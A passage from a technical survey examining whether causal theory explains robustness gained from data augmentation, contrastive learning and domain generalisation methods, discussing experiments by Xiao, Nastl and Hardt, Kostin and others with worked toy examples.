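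Xiao and colleagues then tested species recognition. With five labelled examples per flower species, the standard model reached 67.9% accuracy, and a model with separate spaces for colour and rotation reached 70.9%. On iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, they reached 36.2% and 44.0%. But the standard model had been trained without rotation. When both methods used colour, rotation and texture changes, both scored 72.1% on flowers, and the separate spaces raised iNaturalist accuracy only from 39.5% to 41.7%. Much of the original gain therefore came from more varied augmentation. The rotation test is better evidence that separate spaces preserve information.

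The spaces can still duplicate one another, because content satisfies the invariance required of each space. The method of Eastwood and colleagues discourages this by maximising the joint entropy of all the spaces. A second entropy term, for the content space alone, keeps content from scattering across the style spaces. Their proof assumes that each augmentation changes its own style factor independently of the others. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies separate spaces to music, where changing a recording's pitch might be harmless for recognising the instrument but not for identifying the key.

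An invariance can raise accuracy under one kind of change and lower it under another, even for the same set of objects. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adding rotation augmentation with a separate embedding space raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. The same addition lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 42.7% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

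The causal account defines style by the augmentations, not by what a later task needs, so it is consistent with the loss of useful style. But that loss refutes the idea that one set of augmentations produces a representation suitable for every task. Xiao and colleagues point out that, without labels, one cannot know in advance whether to use rotation. Their rotation test can still show, without human labels, what the encoder has discarded, because the program rotates each image itself and can record the angle. This is only a partial warning, because whether the discarded information matters depends on the task.

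### Factors that change together

Sometimes an augmentation varies the spurious factor only together with something else. A crop changes an object's position, apparent size and visible background at the same time. Colour distortion usually changes an animal and the landscape behind it together, which can leave the contrast between them intact. An encoder can use whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged as a shortcut for matching views of the same image.

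A crude cue, such as average color, can be enough to match the two copies of an image. Suppose an encoder records only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image, and each average has 20 equally common levels, independent of the other two. That gives 8,000 combinations, so in a batch of 256 images, about 97% would have a combination that no other image shared. If both copies of each image kept the same averages, the encoder could match nearly all the pairs without representing any shapes.

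Xiao and colleagues created a similar problem when they applied colour distortion to only one copy in each pair. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 74.9%, which they attribute to the matching task becoming too easy. Doing the same with rotation made almost no difference, so the effect depends on which augmentation is used.

Standard colour distortion does not remove the problem entirely. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that contrastive representations rely more on colour and contain less information about shape than supervised ones. Cropping has a similar side effect. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller crops made networks rely more on texture. Stronger edits can block a shortcut, but they also discard more information, some of which a later task may need.

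The causal account explains only part of this failure. It predicts that an encoder may keep any relation between factors that the augmentations preserve, but not that training will stop at the easiest ones, as it did with crops in the Causal3DIdent experiments. The shared features a network learns first depend on its architecture and training, which a causal graph does not describe.

This failure is the easiest to look for without labels. Before training an encoder, one can try to match the pairs using average colour or another simple measurement. If that succeeds, the proxy task has a shortcut. A failed attempt is less informative, because the network may find a cue that nobody tested.

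### Assumptions and warning signs

The table lists the invariance each technique assumes, a typical sign of failure, and remedies that have helped in at least some experiments.

| Technique | Assumed invariance | Sign of failure | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised augmentation | the edit does not change the label | some classes lose accuracy as the edits get stronger | milder edits for the classes that attract the new errors |
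| text edits that reverse the label | the edits cover the features that determine the label | accuracy falls on types of edit absent from training | more varied edits |
| contrastive learning | spurious factors vary within pairs, and later tasks do not need the factors that vary | replacing the background changes the representation, or the encoder loses a useful factor | matched batches for spurious factors, separate embedding spaces for useful style |
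| masked prediction | the hidden and visible parts share the factors that the task needs | the model relies on texture or nearby details | larger masked blocks and a suitable masking ratio |
| pre-training and fine-tuning | stable features work across the pre-training data, and fine-tuning preserves them | fine-tuning raises accuracy on the target data but lowers it after a shift | more varied pre-training data, training the final layer first, balanced fine-tuning data |

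## Whether causal structure explains the observed robustness

Larger masked blocks, more varied edits and balanced data could all raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to causation. Testing the causal account therefore requires a prediction that does not also follow from rival explanations. The most useful such prediction is that varying a spurious factor in training should make a model robust to changes in that particular factor, while more data from the same distribution should not.

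### Rival explanations

One rival treats augmentation as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training sample. Bouyahia and colleagues build on a known bound for the expected difference between test and training loss:

difference ≤ √(2R²I/m)

Here m is the number of training examples, I is the mutual information between those examples and the trained model, and R limits how much the loss can vary. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that R = ½, and the model retains 50 nats (about 72 bits) of information about 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 0.05. The bound would halve if augmentation reduced the information to 12.5 nats, or if there were four times as many examples with the same I. In experiments on small images of digits and clothing, Bouyahia and colleagues found that augmentation reduced this information.

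Other work in their survey treats augmentation as averaging over a symmetry group. If the correct output is the same for x and −x, adding a reflected copy of every example halves the variance of an estimate at x, regardless of what causes x. Both versions predict better accuracy on ordinary test data and a benefit that shrinks as the dataset grows. Neither explains the earlier regression example, where added noise reduced the weight on a spurious feature but unlimited data would not have.

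A common alternative explanation for contrastive learning is that training maximises the mutual information between the two views' representations. With K images in a batch, this information is at least log K minus the InfoNCE loss, so a lower loss guarantees more of it. But the amount of shared information cannot be the whole explanation, because an encoder that copied the pixels would preserve all of it and a linear classifier could still do badly on its output.

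HaoChen and colleagues (2021) instead describe contrastive learning as clustering a graph. Every possible augmented image is a node, and an edge joins two nodes that can come from the same original. As in the earlier stingray example, matching crops link two photographs, and training pulls their representations together. The representation suits a later task if such links are common within classes and rare between them. A crop of grass can link two photographs of cows as well as a crop of hide can, so this account explains clustering by landscape as well as it explains clustering by animal.

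If no augmented copies overlap, nothing in the graph favours placing two cows together. Suppose an encoder places two cows and two camels at the corners of a square. Swapping two photographs leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because the same four positions are still occupied. A linear classifier can separate the animals perfectly if the cows occupy neighbouring corners, but it gets at most three of the four right if they occupy opposite ones. Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue that the architecture and the training algorithm determine which of these solutions is learned. They found that different networks with the same augmentations and contrastive losses could perform very differently on later tasks.

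| Explanation | Source of the benefit | Prediction that the causal account does not make |
|---|---|---|
| regularisation or a larger sample | the model memorises less | the benefit fades as the dataset grows |
| mutual information | the representation keeps what the views share | more shared information means a better representation |
| overlapping augmentations | shared crops link images of the same class | accuracy depends on how often links cross between classes |
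| architecture | the network favours some solutions over others | results differ between networks with the same augmentations and loss |

Several of these explanations can be true at once.

### Augmentations, methods and scale

Papers that introduce a self-supervised method often change the augmentations and the network too, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) separated these factors by training six methods with five sets of augmentations. The table shows some of their results, measured by the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet. SwAV learns by assigning images to clusters, and DINO is a later method in which one copy of the network learns to match another.

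| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | SwAV | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crops only | 43.6% | 65.8% | 21.4% | 49.8% |
| crops and colour changes | 65.4% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 58.5% |
| BYOL's augmentations | 69.5% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 68.0% |
| multi-crop | 71.2% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 78.0% |

Morningstar and colleagues attribute about 5 percentage points of the improvement between SimCLR and DINO to augmentations, 2.3 to larger models and 2.1 to the training algorithm. The causal account implies that augmentations should matter, since they determine what counts as content, but most rival accounts imply this too. Morningstar and colleagues also tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they measured accuracy rather than robustness.

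The last row is difficult to explain through content and style. Multi-crop mainly adds more and smaller crops to augmentations that already include cropping, so it changes the amount of variation more than the kind, yet it raised DINO's accuracy by 10 points. The method also matters when augmentation is weak. In the first row, all the methods had the same crops, and therefore the same content, but their accuracy ranged from 21.4% to 65.8%.

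Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Moutakanni and colleagues which suggests that designing augmentations does not require prior knowledge. With enough training images, Moutakanni and colleagues obtained strong representations from crops alone. This is evidence against the idea that self-supervised learning succeeds only when a designer knows which factors are style. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because crops usually leave the landscape in both views. Reizinger and colleagues treat it as an open question whether working without prior knowledge limits performance.

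### Causal features in new domains

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests the premise behind the causal account more directly, by checking whether models that use only causes of the target generalize better to new environments. It covers 16 classification tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features by their causal relationship to the target. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them in domains absent from training.

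In one task, the models predict whether a person has diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed four features as causal: sex, education, past smoking and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some, such as obesity and diet, that may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. The full set of 25 also included effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

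| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| accuracy in new domains | all features did best in 16 of 16 tasks, within the margin of error |
| drop in accuracy between domains | significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 of 16 tasks |
| adding effects of the target to its causes | higher accuracy in new domains in 5 of 5 tasks |
| causal training methods, including invariant risk minimisation | no better than standard models with the arguably causal features in 8 of 8 tasks |

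Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result by removing or adding one feature at a time and by trying 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set only in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The successful subsets all left out the skill the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

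Part of the result reflects how little information the causal features carried, not instability in their relations with the target. In the two hospital tasks with the most features, only 5 of 7,491 counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The drop in accuracy in new domains is harder to explain this way. If only the causes had stable relations with the target, models with all the features should have lost more accuracy than the causal models, and they generally did not.

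The study did not test augmentation, self-supervised learning or pre-training, but it bears on the assumption behind the causal account of all three, that causal relations are the ones that stay fixed when circumstances change. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorems but doubt that real tabular data satisfy the theorems' conditions. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

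### Ordinary training as a baseline

Experiments on images had already raised similar doubts. Nastl and Hardt report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared many methods for generalising to new domains, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between environments. No method systematically beat ordinary training. A 2023 benchmark gave similar results for tabular data.

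"Ordinary training" in those image experiments already included pre-training on ImageNet and augmentation with crops and colour changes. The results therefore show that an explicit invariance penalty adds little to these techniques, but not why the techniques work.

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) suggest that methods designed for invariance can discard information needed to generalise. To generalise, a model must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must retain all the information in the input about the causal factors. For example, if horns and hooves both identify cows in every environment, a model that uses only the horns is invariant and may fit the training data perfectly, but it fails on a photograph in which the horns are out of frame.

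This may explain why ensembles, which combine several models, do better than most invariance methods. Different members can rely on different cues, so the ensemble retains more of them. Averaging a single model's weights from different points in training has a similar effect, and Vuong and colleagues report that one such method beats ordinary training by a large margin. Their own method, which encourages invariance while trying to preserve this information, also did well on standard benchmarks. But neither ensembles nor weight averaging uses causal knowledge, and both reduce the influence of chance variation in training, so their success is also consistent with the regularisation account.

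### Unstable causes and stable effects

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks in which using all the features gave the largest advantage. Many features labelled as causal, such as place of birth and race when predicting income, had some of the least stable relations with the target, while many non-causal features had almost perfectly stable ones. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden confounders were present.

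A feature can be correctly labelled as causal and still have an unstable relation to the target. If a target has two causes, its distribution given only one of them changes whenever the distribution of the other changes. The causal account implies stability only when a model conditions on all the direct causes. The reply may also become circular. If researchers reclassify a feature as non-causal whenever its relation to the target is unstable, no result can count against the claim that causal relations are stable.

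Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which restricting the model to the causal feature pays off:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when s was still 1 at test, but the causal model did better when s was −1. If the features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the causal model has the lower squared error only when s is below ½. The non-causal features must therefore lose more than half of their predictive effect before leaving them out reduces the error.

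Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features did best only after a strong shift. Similarly, in an example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a causally constrained model had a higher error than an unconstrained one on the original distribution, but a lower error after the correlations among the features changed.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, propose that hidden confounders whose distribution varies between environments explain both main findings: the advantage of using all features and the strength of ordinary training. A small model shows how a non-causal feature can help:

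X := U + noise,  Y := X + U,  W := U + noise

U is a hidden confounder with variance 1, and W has no effect on Y. The noise has variance 1 in X and ¼ in W. If the mean of U rises from 0 in training to t in a new environment, the best training predictor based on X alone has an expected squared error of 1/2 + t²/4. Adding W reduces this to 1/6 + t²/36. At t = 2, the errors are 1.5 and about 0.28. W makes the predictor more accurate and less sensitive to the shift because it contains information about U.

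In the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, boosted decision trees using only causal features were 69.9% accurate in new domains, compared with 76.7% using arguably causal features and 77.0% using all features. For an ordinary neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Adding the arguably causal features produced most of the gain, and the remaining features made little difference. This fits a causal explanation with hidden variables but counts against the simple rule that a robust model should use only known causes.

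### Average scores and worst-case guarantees

Another reply is that Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in the domains that existing benchmarks provide, whereas the theorems concern worst-case risk over all allowed interventions. A causal predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk and still be less accurate than another predictor in every domain tested. This reconciles the theorems with the results, but it makes the worst-case guarantee of limited value to someone who expects only ordinary changes of hospital or region.

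Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features works so well because the domains may be reweighted versions of one another, so that the most accurate classifier for one domain is also the most accurate for the rest. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the training and test environments in Colored MNIST contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label, but in such different proportions that the colour that predicts one label in training predicts the other in testing.

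Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods should now provide real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. The candidates they mention include predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system and recognising animals in camera-trap pictures from new locations.

### The size of the shift and the number of labels

How strong does a shift have to be? Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate the answer:

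Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise,  X₃ := Y + noise,  X₄ := Y + noise

X₁ and X₂ cause the target, as genetic risk and sun exposure cause skin cancer, and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms. X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, additive shifts of size t affect X₁, X₂ and X₃, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. The table shows the expected squared error in the new environment for linear models trained on unlimited data from the old one.

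| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| causes and the stable symptom (X₁, X₂, X₄) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| causes only (X₁, X₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ only | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

A model that uses all the predictors beats one that uses only the causes until t exceeds about 2.4, and the causes alone never do better than the causes with the stable symptom. The last row uses only X₁, which invariant causal prediction would select if only X₁ had varied between the training environments. X₁ is a true cause, but a model that uses it alone does worse than one that uses all the predictors, whatever the size of the shift.

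A few labelled examples from the new environment can help a learner choose between such models. The number needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the models' errors in that environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that if the better of two models is close to the best possible, a learner can match it with a number of labels proportional to 1/Δ, beyond a fixed minimum. With fewer than some multiple of 1/Δ, no algorithm can do so reliably. Between the first two rows, Δ is about 0.06 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3, so the smaller shift requires about 15 times as many labels, though a wrong choice there also adds less error.

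They simulated this example with three learners that had different levels of causal knowledge. One knew the causal graph and which variables had shifted, another had only the results of invariance tests, and the third considered every subset of the inputs. All three had similar errors when the shift was small or large. When the shift was intermediate and there were only four labels, learners with less causal knowledge had larger errors because they had more candidate models to choose from. Eight labels reduced the difference.

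One of their experiments with real data shows how hard such knowledge can be to obtain. The data were measurements of ten genes, and no subset of inputs passed the invariance test for the chosen target. They therefore gave their method all 512 subsets, which amounts to using no causal knowledge.

### Invariance without causation

A method can recover latent factors from an invariance that has no causal origin, as the earlier test with an impossible "intervention" showed. This conceptual objection would apply even if every experiment had favoured the causal account. Yao and colleagues show that 30 published results on recovering latent factors follow from one general theorem, which requires the representation to preserve the information in the chosen factors and to respect a known invariance.

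The invariance can take several forms. Two views of a scene may share the exact value of a factor, while two environments may share only its distribution. Video frames may share a rule for how one state leads to the next, and different tasks may depend on the same factors. As with next-token prediction, the success of contrastive training cannot show which of two causal models is true if both imply the same data.

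Yao and colleagues also applied the idea to videos of groups of three ants, in which biologists wanted to know how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. A network labels the behaviour in each frame, and the researchers estimate the effect from its labels. Errors that differ between videos can bias that estimate. They trained the network to minimise

R₁ + … + R_K + λ × variance of (R₁, …, R_K)

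where R₁ to R_K are the losses for different videos. In one setting, the estimate's average bias, relative to the true effect, fell from 100% with ordinary training to 20% at λ = 100. Much larger values of λ made the results worse. The penalty helped answer a causal question, but it refers only to equal losses and does not mention causes. Risk extrapolation, the method this penalty comes from, brought no advantage in Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks, so equalising losses is not reliably useful either.

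Causal knowledge can give a reason to expect one invariance to survive a particular change and another to fail. Suppose X₄ in the skin cancer example is a laboratory measurement whose relation to the disease was the same in all the training hospitals. The data alone give no reason to distrust this relation. Someone who knows how the measurement works can predict that new laboratory equipment might change it while leaving the effect of sun exposure on the disease unchanged. Replacing the equipment would test that prediction, but data from another hospital with the same equipment would not.

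### From theorems to trained networks

Even a correct theorem about invariance may not describe the networks people use. Reizinger and colleagues list the gaps between practice and identifiability theory, the study of when a learner can recover latent factors. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it does not establish how many examples or how large a batch a method needs. Its simple models of augmentation do not capture heavy crops, and it omits network initialisation and the mechanisms that keep non-contrastive methods from collapsing.

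Training is a particular problem because an encoder can get close to the lowest possible loss without representing any shapes. The earlier encoder that records only average colours has an expected contrastive loss of about 0.02 if the similarity score is sharp enough, compared with about 5.5 when every image has the same representation. It therefore achieves more than 99% of the possible reduction, and a training run may make little visible progress beyond it.

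Reizinger and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by making theories more realistic and methods simpler. One simpler method is DIET, which trains a network to recognise each image in the dataset as its own class. It performs comparably to other self-supervised methods without many of their special components, and it provably recovers latent factors under stated assumptions.

They also criticise the habit of judging representations by ImageNet accuracy. This test can refute claims about factors that help identify the class, but it is uninformative about other factors. A representation that also records an object's orientation may score no higher than one that discards it, or even slightly lower. Most comparisons between augmentations and methods rely on this measure, so they leave the causal account's predictions about the other factors largely untested.
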